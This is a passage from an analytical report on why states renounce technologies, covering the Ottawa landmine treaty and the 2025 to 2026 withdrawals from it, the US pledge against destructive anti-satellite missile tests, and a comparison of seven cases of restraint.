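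Campaigners also had to answer the argument that armies needed mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked a retired British army engineer, Patrick Blagden, to examine how armies had used them in 26 conflicts since 1940. His 1996 study found that anti-personnel mines had rarely if ever decided the outcome of a war, and that the harm to civilians far outweighed their limited military value. The ICRC was campaigning for a ban and had reason to welcome this result, but a number of serving and retired officers also endorsed it. If they were right, an army would lose about as little by giving up mines as the United States had lost by giving up biological weapons.

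### Canada's challenge to other governments

Until the early 1990s, Canada made a small plastic mine that soldiers called the Elsie. In January 1996 it announced that it would no longer make, export or use anti-personnel mines, and it destroyed the last of its stock of 92,551 in 1997. Canada gave up little, because its only neighbour by land was the United States and no Canadian manufacturer still depended on orders for mines.

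Canada took a bigger risk when it decided to campaign for a ban. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. At the close he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a treaty that nobody had yet drafted. Negotiations in the usual forums could have taken many years, and any large military power could have blocked the result. Axworthy planned to negotiate outside those forums with a group of small and middle-sized countries that already agreed on a ban, and to work closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL).

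But the treaty might not include the countries that mattered most. The United States, Russia and China had some of the world's largest stocks of mines. South Africa, a former producer, chaired the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. The United States attended and asked for exceptions for Korea and for mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines, a long delay, and an easier way to withdraw in wartime. The other delegates refused, and the United States did not sign.

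Governments adopted the text on 18 September. The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October. In Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Egypt and Iran still object that the negotiators bypassed the UN.

The ban earned Canada a reputation as a country that could lead the world on a humanitarian question, and the agreement became known as the Ottawa Treaty, after its capital. It added little to Canada's security, since nobody was likely to lay mines against the country.

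### What the treaty achieved

Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They may not attach reservations to these promises. They may keep some mines for training, and mines that only a vehicle can set off remain legal.

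No inspectorate checks whether members comply. Members report on themselves every year, and the ICBL's researchers collect what evidence they can. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes this work as an attempt by civil society to hold governments to account. Members can also ask one another for an explanation through the UN secretary-general. Thailand did so in July 2025, after mines injured several of its soldiers on the Cambodian border, and accused Cambodia, also a member, of laying them recently. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, but a British mine expert who had worked there judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

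The treaty's largest achievement is the destruction of stockpiled mines. Ninety-four members have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still have stocks. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

Casualties from mines and other explosives left over from war fell for more than a decade but then rose again. Researchers recorded about 25 people killed or injured a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties in 2025, or about 19 a day, the most since 2020 and 10 percent more than in 2024. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). The true figures are certainly higher, since nobody records every accident in a war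 zone.

The rise does not show that members have broken their promises. Half of the casualties in 2025 were in two countries that have not joined the treaty. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, where many of the victims were civilians returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Armed groups also make their own mines, which caused more casualties than any other type of weapon in the 2024 count. A treaty between governments does little to restrain these groups, which have used mines in ten member countries.

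### The states that stayed out

The ban had some influence on countries that never joined. Every year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty. Votes in favour rose from 142 in 1997, when no country voted against, to 173 in 2024, when only Russia did. Several states outside the treaty, including India, Pakistan and South Korea, say they share its humanitarian aims but have special security needs. The ban has not influenced other non-members. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the ICBL began reporting in 1999, and Russia has used at least 13 types of mine in Ukraine since 2022.

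The United States followed much of the ban without accepting it. Its forces had last used anti-personnel mines in the Gulf War of 1991, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, and it was one of the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work in 2024. But its policy depended on the president:

| Year | American policy |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The United States suspends exports |
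| 1998 | Bill Clinton aims to join the treaty by 2006 if the military finds substitutes |
| 2004 | George W. Bush drops that aim but promises to give up mines that cannot deactivate themselves |
| 2014 | Barack Obama limits use to the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Donald Trump lifts the limit |
| 2022 | Joe Biden restores it |
| 2024 | Biden sends anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, orders an end to Biden's limits |

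Biden's decision in November 2024 to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine broke his own policy, under which the United States would not transfer such mines or help others do what the treaty forbids. Ukraine was a member of the treaty and had promised not to acquire them. A restraint that a president adopts alone is easy for that president to set aside, and Biden did so to help a friendly country at war.

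### Five members leave

The withdrawals of 2025 began in March, when Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a similar treaty banning weapons that scatter many small bombs. Its government argued that it needed every available means of defence against Russia, and that its neighbours had never joined.

On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention as well. They said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced the same intention on 1 April. Parliaments approved the decisions, and the five countries left on these dates:

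| Country | Joined | Notified the UN | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Until shortly before the withdrawals, parts of their own militaries had advised against leaving. The ICBL cites a Latvian military assessment of January 2024 that opposed withdrawal. The commander of the Latvian forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said mines worked poorly against armoured troops, guarding minefields around the clock would take many people, and more modern weapons could do the job better. In December 2024 the commander of the Estonian forces, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. The Finnish forces had written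 in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability.

These officers largely agreed with the Red Cross study, so the governments cannot have left simply because their armies demanded it. Politicians had drawn a different lesson from the war in Ukraine, where dense Russian minefields helped stop the 2023 Ukrainian offensive. In Finland, a group of legislators and former officials launched an initiative for withdrawal in 2024. American policy may also explain the timing. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and briefly cut off military aid to Ukraine in early March, two weeks before the four ministers made their recommendation. The ministers spoke of Russia and Belarus, so this connection is only a guess, but a country that doubts its allies has more reason to want its own weapons.

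The treaty's rules also gave the five a reason to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the country is then at war, it stays bound until the war ends. The negotiators wanted to prevent armies from dropping the ban just when they were most tempted to use mines. As a result, a country that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister said that there was no immediate military threat and that the aim was to prepare. Anyone drafting a withdrawal clause for an AI agreement would face the same difficulty.

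### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw because it was already at war, so on 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. In an explanatory note, the government cited a rule in the law of treaties that allows a state to suspend some agreements after a "fundamental change of circumstances". It argued that when Ukraine accepted the mine ban, it was relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia had promised not to attack it.

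The ICBL replies that the ban applies in all circumstances and that its drafters had wars in mind, so a war cannot count as an unforeseen change. This is a strong argument, because a ban does little good if it lapses whenever someone is likely to use the weapon. The ICBL's further claim, that the rule on changed circumstances does not apply during armed conflict, is weaker, because the article it cites leaves open how war affects treaties. According to Global Rift, Canada and the UN also hold that the treaty does not allow a suspension. Ukraine has an obvious reason to disagree, since it is fighting an enemy that has never accepted the ban. The Ukrainian foreign ministry has complained that this gives the enemy an advantage.

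### How others responded

The president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in June 2025 that the consensus against mines was "starting to fracture". She also rejected the idea that modern mines could be safe for civilians. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he was gravely concerned and launched a campaign to defend the treaty. Japan's Ichikawa Tomiko, who presided over the members' meetings, acknowledged the five countries' fears but called their decision a marked setback. Axworthy and twenty other prominent people signed an appeal for the five countries to reconsider.

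Yet the ICBL describes the public reaction of members as relatively muted. It counted at least 22 of the 166 members that had expressed concern individually, although the African Group also spoke for its members. Many European governments were reluctant to criticise allies that border Russia. None of the critics could offer the five a substitute for the mines or a new security guarantee, and all five went ahead with their withdrawals.

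Lebanon joined the treaty in 2026, bringing its membership to 162. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to recommit to the ban, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). Canada still calls the treaty a core priority.

### Starting production again

Finland is trying to rebuild the stockpile of anti-personnel mines it destroyed after joining the Ottawa Treaty in 2012. It had more than a million mines when it joined. It destroyed over a million, most of them by 2015, and kept more than 12,000 for training. Now it wants to buy a million new ones for about 100 million euros, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). The army hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027, start production by 2028 and receive the full order in the 2030s. It plans to keep the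 mines in warehouses unless there is an emergency.

Finland will therefore need at least four years from its departure to replace its mines, and planning and purchasing will take about half of that time. The technology is simple. According to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said that about half a dozen Finnish companies could make the mines, including ordinary machining firms. A country that has dismantled a nuclear weapons programme has to recover rare materials and skills to rebuild it, but almost any industrial country keeps the ability to make mines.

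Poland consulted manufacturers in the summer of 2026, and a company in Bydgoszcz hopes to produce millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*. Lithuania also says it will make mines. The withdrawals have thus given firms that expect orders for mines a reason to oppose rejoining the treaty.

### Who left and who stayed

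None of the five had led the campaign for the ban. They joined between 2003 and 2012, after most other countries. The governments that pushed hardest for it in the 1990s, such as Canada, Austria, Norway, Belgium and South Africa, are all still members. This pattern fits the distinction, also seen in the nuclear cases, between governments that are persuaded by a norm and governments that follow it to protect their standing.

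The five also attended the treaty's meetings regularly, voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in a statement that reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty and urged every state to join. Less than six months later, Finland announced that it would leave. Before then, an observer could not have told from its public conduct that its commitment was weaker than Norway's.

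Geography explains the pattern at least as well. Canada, Austria, Belgium and South Africa have no land border with Russia and lost little by giving up mines. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long. If Finland had led the campaign and Canada had joined late, Finland might well have left anyway.

Norway is the most useful comparison because it hosted the final negotiations and borders Russia. It has stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals, which suggests that leading a campaign can make a government less willing to leave. But Norway's border with Russia is shorter than Finland's, at about 200 kilometres, and lies in the far north. Norway has also been in NATO since 1949, while Finland joined in 2023, so Norway's example cannot settle the question. Sweden was a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons in the 1960s but has turned to nuclear deterrence since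 Russia invaded Ukraine, so leading a campaign does not always keep a government committed when the threat returns.

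## The United States and anti-satellite missile tests

In April 2022 the United States promised to stop tests in which a missile destroys a satellite, and on the same day it asked other governments to promise the same. This was a smaller step than Canada took with landmines, because the United States kept its missiles, while Canada destroyed its landmines before it hosted the signing of a treaty against them. Dozens of countries matched the American promise, but China, Russia and India, the only others that have destroyed satellites this way, did not. The promise still stood in late 2026, although by then American officials were leaving it out of their UN statements on space and had announced that the United States has weapons in orbit.

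### What a destructive test does

A direct-ascent missile climbs from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers itself into a satellite's path. The kill vehicle needs no explosive, because the two meet at several kilometres a second and the collision shatters both. The kill vehicle is too slow to stay in orbit, so its fragments soon fall back to Earth, but the satellite was already in orbit and many of its fragments stay there.

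Those fragments spread into a band around the planet that other satellites have to cross. Trackers can follow pieces larger than about 10 centimetres, so operators can try to avoid them, but much smaller pieces can also wreck a satellite. More than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than one centimetre are in orbit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). How long a piece stays up depends mainly on its height. A few hundred kilometres up, traces of air slow it until it falls and burns, often within months. Above 800 kilometres, it can circle for decades.

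Debris from an anti-satellite missile test endangers the country that fired the missile as well as others. When Russia destroyed one of its old satellites in November 2021, the seven people aboard the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. Two of them were Russian, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.

Four countries have destroyed a satellite with a direct-ascent missile:

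| Date | Country | Target | Height | Trackable pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | Solwind, a research satellite | 555 km | 285 |
| January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C, a weather satellite | 865 km | 3,536 |
| February 2008 | United States | USA-193, a spy satellite | about 250 km | 174 |
| March 2019 | India | Microsat-R, a satellite launched as a target | about 300 km | about 130 |
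| November 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet satellite | about 480 km | more than 1,500 |

The American figures come from *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) and the Chinese figure from *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), both fact sheets by the Secure World Foundation, an American research group. The Russian figure is an early count from U.S. Space Command, which also expected hundreds of thousands of smaller pieces (*Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*, 2021).

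The Chinese test did by far the most harm, because it produced the most debris and took place at the highest altitude. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces 73 percent of all tracked debris now in orbit to 20 sources, including this test. Weapons tests by the four countries, including older Soviet tests of weapons that attacked from orbit, have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026).

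### An earlier halt, and the shot of 2008

The United States had stopped such tests once before. In the 1980s its air force planned to buy 112 missiles that F-15 fighters would launch from a steep climb, and one of them destroyed the satellite Solwind in 1985. That year Congress barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also held off. In 1986 Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban, according to *Golden Dome*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The air force aimed two missiles at stars, which the ban allowed. The administration cancelled the programme in 1988 for budgetary, technical and political reasons, when only fifteen missiles had been made.

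In February 2008 the navy destroyed USA-193, a spy satellite that had stopped responding soon after launch. It used the SM-3, a ship-launched interceptor designed to stop ballistic missiles. The government said it wanted to protect people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel. Grego (2011), in *The AntiSatellite Capability of the Phased Adaptive Approach Missile Defense System*, notes that about 70 tons of debris fall out of orbit each year without being shot down and without hurting anyone. Whatever the motive, the navy showed that a missile-defence interceptor could hit a satellite.

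### The pledge and the vote

Russia's anti-satellite missile test in November 2021 revived the debate over such tests. Two weeks later Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, said that the Pentagon would like all countries to give up tests that create debris, suggesting that the armed services, the weapon's most likely supporters, were not opposed to stopping. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" and wanted this to become an international norm, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022). The promise did not depend on what Russia or China did.

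Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France had made the same commitment by the end of November, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). The United States told a UN committee that the total had reached 38 states by 2024.

On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding American resolution that asked every government to make the same promise as the United States. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria voted against it (Via Satellite, 2022). India abstained.

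The vote makes support look broader than it is. A government can vote for a resolution without giving anything up, and only about a fifth of the UN's members have made the promise themselves, short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. The critical states, in their sense, are the three countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite, and none of them has made the promise.

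### Why the promise cost so little

By 2022 the United States had not destroyed a satellite for 14 years and had little left to prove. It also had other ways to keep the skill. According to the Federation of American Scientists, missile-defence interceptors and anti-satellite missiles use the same kinds of rocket motor, guidance and payload, so a country that can build one can build the other. A missile that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometres can lift it to about 1,000 kilometres if it flies straight up. Satellites are often easier to hit than warheads, because they follow predictable paths and are not hidden among decoys, as warheads may be.

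The United States can therefore keep firing SM-3s at test missiles, whose fragments fall back to Earth, and learn much of what it would learn from hitting a satellite. For the 2008 shot, technicians gave three SM-3s what the navy called a "one-time software modification". According to the Secure World Foundation, no adversary can verify whether other SM-3s have had the same change. This latent capability is unusually close to use, since the missiles are already in service and may need only new software.

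The pledge is also narrow. It does not limit building or deploying missiles, or using them in war. It does not stop a country from firing a missile close to a satellite without hitting it, as the United States did repeatedly in the 1960s with a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead. It also does not cover jamming and cyberattacks, which can replace missiles in many situations and leave no debris. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) finds that countries have used only these non-destructive methods against space systems in active conflicts.

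Other governments can easily check whether a country keeps the promise. Radars in several countries would detect a satellite breaking into hundreds of pieces, so the country that fired could not hide it. According to a Lowy Institute article, this would be the easiest space rule to put into law because it needs no disputed definitions. A ban on weapons in orbit would have to define a weapon, which is difficult because a satellite that can repair another can also disable it.

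In return for giving up the tests, the United States stood to gain more than most countries. Its companies and agencies ran over half of the world's working satellites in 2022, so it had the most to lose from debris. It had made a similar trade in its campaign against biological weapons.

Giving up the tests still had a drawback. A military planner might argue that nobody can fully trust a weapon without destroying something with it, and that the next SM-3 model may need a test that the old one did not. In wartime, however, the United States would be free to fire the missile at a satellite and see whether it works.

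### Does the pledge lock in a lead?

Russia and China objected that a promise not to test does not restrict the weapons themselves, and that it suits a country that has already finished testing. At UN talks in July 2026, some governments repeated the first objection, arguing that a test ban was too narrow because it did not cover development, deployment, use or space-based weapons.

The second objection is a version of a general argument about lock-in. A country that is ahead has reason to propose a limit just after it has passed the point where the limit would hold it back, because the limit then stops others from catching up. The NPT, for example, recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under a ban on destructive anti-satellite tests, only the four countries that have already carried out such tests would know that their missiles work.

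The argument is weak for China and Russia, because both had already hit a satellite. A ban would freeze their knowledge at the same stage as America's. It would do more to restrict countries that have not tested and might want to, such as Iran, which voted against the resolution. Some Indian commentators had urged their government to test an anti-satellite missile before a ban could shut India out as the NPT had, and India did so in 2019. Most of the 155 governments that voted in favour had no such missile and no plan for one, so they lost nothing by the ban, and they use the same orbits.

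The US pledge to limit anti-satellite missile tests can be seen as locking in an American advantage. The United States leads in interceptors and satellites, and the pledge protects its satellites without limiting its interceptors. Limiting the missiles themselves would have required the United States to give up part of its missile defence, so Washington limited the tests instead.

The United States replies that governments can agree to limit behaviour that everyone can see, but that bans on objects fail because nobody can define or check them. The SM-3 interceptor illustrates the difficulty. If outsiders cannot tell which interceptors can hit a satellite, they could not verify a ban on anti-satellite missiles unless it also covered much of missile defence.

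The United States also criticises the treaty against placing weapons in space that China and Russia propose as an alternative. According to *Space security governance* (Raju 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the United States says the draft fails to define a space weapon properly, leaves out many threats and has no adequate means of verification. The draft would stop the orbital interceptors that the United States wants but let China and Russia keep their ground-launched missiles. The Lowy Institute's writer concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values.

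The pledge seems self-interested, but it still has value because everyone who uses low orbits is better off without another test like China's in 2007. The motive matters more for predicting how the United States would act if the rule began to hurt its interests.

### Where the pledge stands in 2026

The Trump administration has not withdrawn the pledge or carried out a destructive test, but it has stopped campaigning for the pledge. In October 2025 the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it favoured non-binding measures, which would include the 2022 pledge, but did not mention the pledge itself. In the same statement, the United States called rival proposals for binding treaties "unverifiable, hypocritical". Soon afterwards the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the yearly resolution on preventing an arms race in space.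 According to the Lowy Institute, an American delegate listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space in July 2026 but did not include the pledge.

Nothing in American law would stop a president from dropping the 2022 pledge. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote in December 2022, but these lapsed when that Congress ended, and nobody has since filed a bill to make the pledge binding. The pledge is unconditional, unlike the 1985 ban, which had the force of law but depended on Soviet restraint.

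Plans for missile defence and space weapons have shifted the competition to systems that the pledge does not cover. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors on satellites. He put its cost at 175 billion dollars, while independent estimates range from 161 billion to 542 billion. The interceptors could also attack satellites, according to the Secure World Foundation (2025). The pledge covers only direct-ascent missiles, so the United States could destroy a satellite with an orbiting interceptor and create the same kind of debris without violating the pledge. The United States had awarded at least one contract for prototypes by April 2026.

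China and Russia jointly condemned the plan in May 2025, saying it would turn space into an arena for armed confrontation. America's partners in the 2022 pledge said little. Raju found that Canada, the first country to join the pledge after the United States, was the only ally to take a public position in 2025. Its defence minister said Canada should join Golden Dome.

On 14 September 2026 the air force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons", the first American acknowledgement of weapons in space. The U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026) publicised the speech. Meink did not say whether the weapons destroy their targets or disable them, for example by jamming, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said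 the next day that they could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks", which suggests they might target satellites that help an enemy on the ground. China warned of an arms race, and Russia said there was still time to prevent one, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026).

In early December an American military official confirmed that China had tested a weapon in space, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* (2026). *China's recent space test adds to orbital weapon drumbeat* (Lawrence, 2026) connects the test with the American disclosure. Even if China had joined the 2022 pledge, it would still have been free to test weapons that attack from orbit.

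## What the cases share and where they differ

The United States gave up very little when it stopped destroying satellites, and in this it was typical. In six of the seven cases, the state gave up something that was worth little to it or was losing its value. The same five questions have these answers for each case:

| Case | Worth when the state stopped | Who defended it | What changed | What the state kept | What it gained by campaigning |
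|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, nuclear weapons (1968) | Doubtful: unfinished, and might draw an attack | The military command, until the 1960s | Officers preferred other weapons and counted on American help; voters turned against the bomb | Reactors, know-how and presumed American protection | A seat in the disarmament talks, and limits on others |
| United States, biological weapons (1969) | Little, beside nuclear weapons | The Joint Chiefs, half-heartedly | Scandals over chemical weapons; a new president's review | Defensive research and chemical weapons | Rivals and poorer states under the same ban |
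| Australia, whaling (1979) | Very little: the last company had closed | The premier of Western Australia | Foreign buyers left; voters turned against whaling | Nothing of importance | Satisfied voters and, later, more whales to watch |
| United States, CFCs (1978–87) | A great deal, apart from spray cans | DuPont and other producers, until 1986 | Ozone science; fear of rules for American firms alone | Time to develop substitutes | Competitors under the same limits, and fewer skin cancers |
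| South Africa, nuclear weapons (1989–91) | Little, once Cuban troops were leaving Angola | The arms company and the atomic agency, weakly | Peace in Angola; a new president | Highly enriched uranium | Standing abroad, mostly for the next government |
| Canada, landmines (1996–97) | Little: no hostile neighbour | Nobody with much influence | An international campaign against mines | The ability to make mines again | A reputation for leadership |
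| United States, anti-satellite tests (2022) | Little: the missile had already worked | Nobody in public | Russia's test of 2021 | The missiles, and the right to use them in war | Less debris near its own satellites |

### Which conditions hold

Nine conditions might explain these decisions. In the next table, "yes" means the condition held when the state committed itself, and "partly" means it held weakly or only for some of the people involved. A dash means the condition does not apply. Some entries are judgements that a historian of the case could dispute.

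| Condition | Sweden | Biological weapons | Whaling | CFCs | South Africa | Landmines | Satellite tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or falling value | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Weak or divided constituency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduced threat | No | No | – | – | Yes | Partly | No |
| New leader or government | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
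| Outside inducements | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Public opposition | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Retained latency | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Gains from campaigning | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven cases share only two features, a weak or divided constituency for the technology and some gain from campaigning against it. Much of the evidence of weakness or division predates the decisions, so the judgment does not rest only on hindsight. Sweden's commander-in-chief stopped demanding the bomb three years before Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Cheynes Beach company announced its closure four months before the inquiry reported, and DuPont accepted international limits a year before the Montreal conference. The closest case to an exception is the American ban on CFC spray cans, which DuPont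 opposed, but many consumers had already turned away from the sprays by then. No government in the seven cases overrode a united and determined constituency.

The next condition is low or falling value, and CFCs are the only clear exception. It overlaps with the conditions involving substitutes and constituencies, because a substitute makes a technology less valuable and its defenders then start to want something else. Swedish officers came to prefer a new fighter, and DuPont came to prefer selling the replacements for CFCs. Value, substitutes and constituencies are therefore more like steps in one process than separate causes. South Africa and Canada did without a substitute because they no longer had much need for the weapon.

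The value that matters is the value to whoever makes the decision. A technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the world while any one government or company would gain too little to fight for it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises research on technologies that societies held back although they promised great benefits. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Korzekwa credits social norms, especially among scientists, but says the biggest reason for doubt is that it is unclear who could have captured the benefits.

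Public opposition helped in four cases and had some effect in a fifth. It is not necessary, though, since South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons when hardly any South Africans knew they existed. A new leader is not necessary either, since Tage Erlander and Malcolm Fraser both ended policies they had carried on for years. New leadership may matter more when a state already has nuclear weapons. Bourdais Park and Chung find that in Belarus, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine, the four states that gave them up, a change of regime and the upheaval in world politics after the Cold War reinforced each other.

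Of these cases, only South Africa clearly fits the explanation that states give up weapons only when threats recede. Nixon renounced biological weapons at the height of the arms race, Sweden signed the NPT while it still feared a Soviet invasion, and the United States made its pledge on anti-satellite tests five months after a Russian test. The security model fits these cases only if it allows for substitutes for the weapons given up.

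Outside inducements were not decisive in any of the seven cases, though they had some influence on the Swedish armed forces and may have sped up South Africa's entry into the NPT. Möser (2025), in *Disarmament dividend*, concludes from the South African case that an offer to lift sanctions is unlikely to work on a country sanctioned for several reasons at once.

In all five weapons cases, the state kept some means of returning to the weapon, from South Africa's uranium, which is under international safeguards, to American interceptors that may need only new software. It is hard to tell from seven cases whether these means made the decision to reverse easier or were simply left over from the earlier work.

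### Why some states go on to campaign

A state that gives up a technology gains most from campaigning against it when other states' continued use would harm it. The United States could not protect the ozone layer alone, and DuPont did not want to lose customers to European firms that faced no limits. Other states' behavior mattered less in the campaign against biological weapons, because American officials thought their country would be safe even if others cheated. Still, the ban also denied poorer states a cheap weapon.

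Other governments sought international standing. Canada gained little security from the mine ban but became known as the country that brought it about. South Africa went from being isolated to being able to mediate between states with and without nuclear weapons, and Möser calls the influence it gained a "disarmament dividend". The ANC received most of this dividend, although its opponents had dismantled the bombs.

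Domestic groups best explain Australia's campaign. Fraser had made an election promise, and voters who thought whaling was cruel had no reason to care less about whales that Japan killed. Campaigns also gain defenders over time, such as South Africa's disarmament diplomats and Australia's whale-watching companies.

Some campaigns against a technology also protect something the state wants to keep. Nixon gave up biological weapons and backed a treaty against them partly so that he could defend keeping chemical ones. The American pledge of 2022 covered anti-satellite tests, so it left missile defence untouched and made orbits safer for the United States, which has the most satellites.

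In most of the cases, the state campaigning for a limit already met it or could meet it cheaply. Under the Montreal Protocol, however, the United States still had to halve its own use of CFCs by 1998, at an estimated cost of $21 billion. Of the treaties, the Protocol also has the strongest penalties for staying out and offers the most money for joining, probably because a government that has to pay for a limit, and needs other countries to keep it, has good reason to insist on rules that work. The Biological Weapons Convention and the satellite pledge required little of the United States, which accepted the first without inspections and the second without a treaty.

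All seven states still keep the limit they first accepted, but their campaigning has been less steady. Australia, Canada and South Africa still campaign, and none of them has had to choose between the cause and its own defence. Sweden changed course when it turned to allies with nuclear weapons for protection. The American campaigns have depended a good deal on who was president.

### The problem with studying only reversals

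All seven cases are reversals, so they cannot show by themselves what causes a reversal. If the states that kept their weapons also had divided constituencies and doubtful arsenals, those conditions would not explain the reversals. A fair test must therefore include such states.

The historical record is also biased in the opposite direction, making restraint look rarer than it was. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that were never built. These include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust", and a 10-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some abandoned projects probably left no public record. When historians do find an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never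 have worked. Maas adds that the motive for abandoning a project is often hard to establish, and that in some cases it really was cost or technical failure.

Nuclear weapons are the only technology here with enough cases to count. *Atomic Ambiguity* reports that thirty-one states have at some time been able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and thirteen have had nuclear weapons. Nine of the thirteen still have them, and four gave them up.

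### What the statistical studies find

In *Delaying Doomsday*, Mehta (2020) tracked every state that has engaged in nuclear weapons activity over time, recording the political, military and economic rewards outsiders offered and the economic or military penalties they imposed. She then tested whether states that were offered rewards or faced penalties were more likely to stop. The results support her theory of inducements, including the role of new leaders.

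Air University's review of *Delaying Doomsday* criticizes the book for recording sanctions only as present or absent, so a travel ban on a few officials counts the same as cutting a whole industry off from world trade. It also objects that fear of attack is one reason states want the bomb, so a threat of force could push a government toward it or away from it.

Petrovics (2021) tested that possibility in *The Right Tool for the Job*. For each year from 1945 to 2012, the study records which of ten policies each state with a weapons programme faced, and whether the state expanded or cut back its plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium in the following year. Cuts were rare, occurring in about 8 percent of the years observed. States with an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation cut back in 12 percent of years, against 5 percent for states without one. States with limited defence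 agreements also cut back more often, at 14 percent against 6, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for other policies and for the period.

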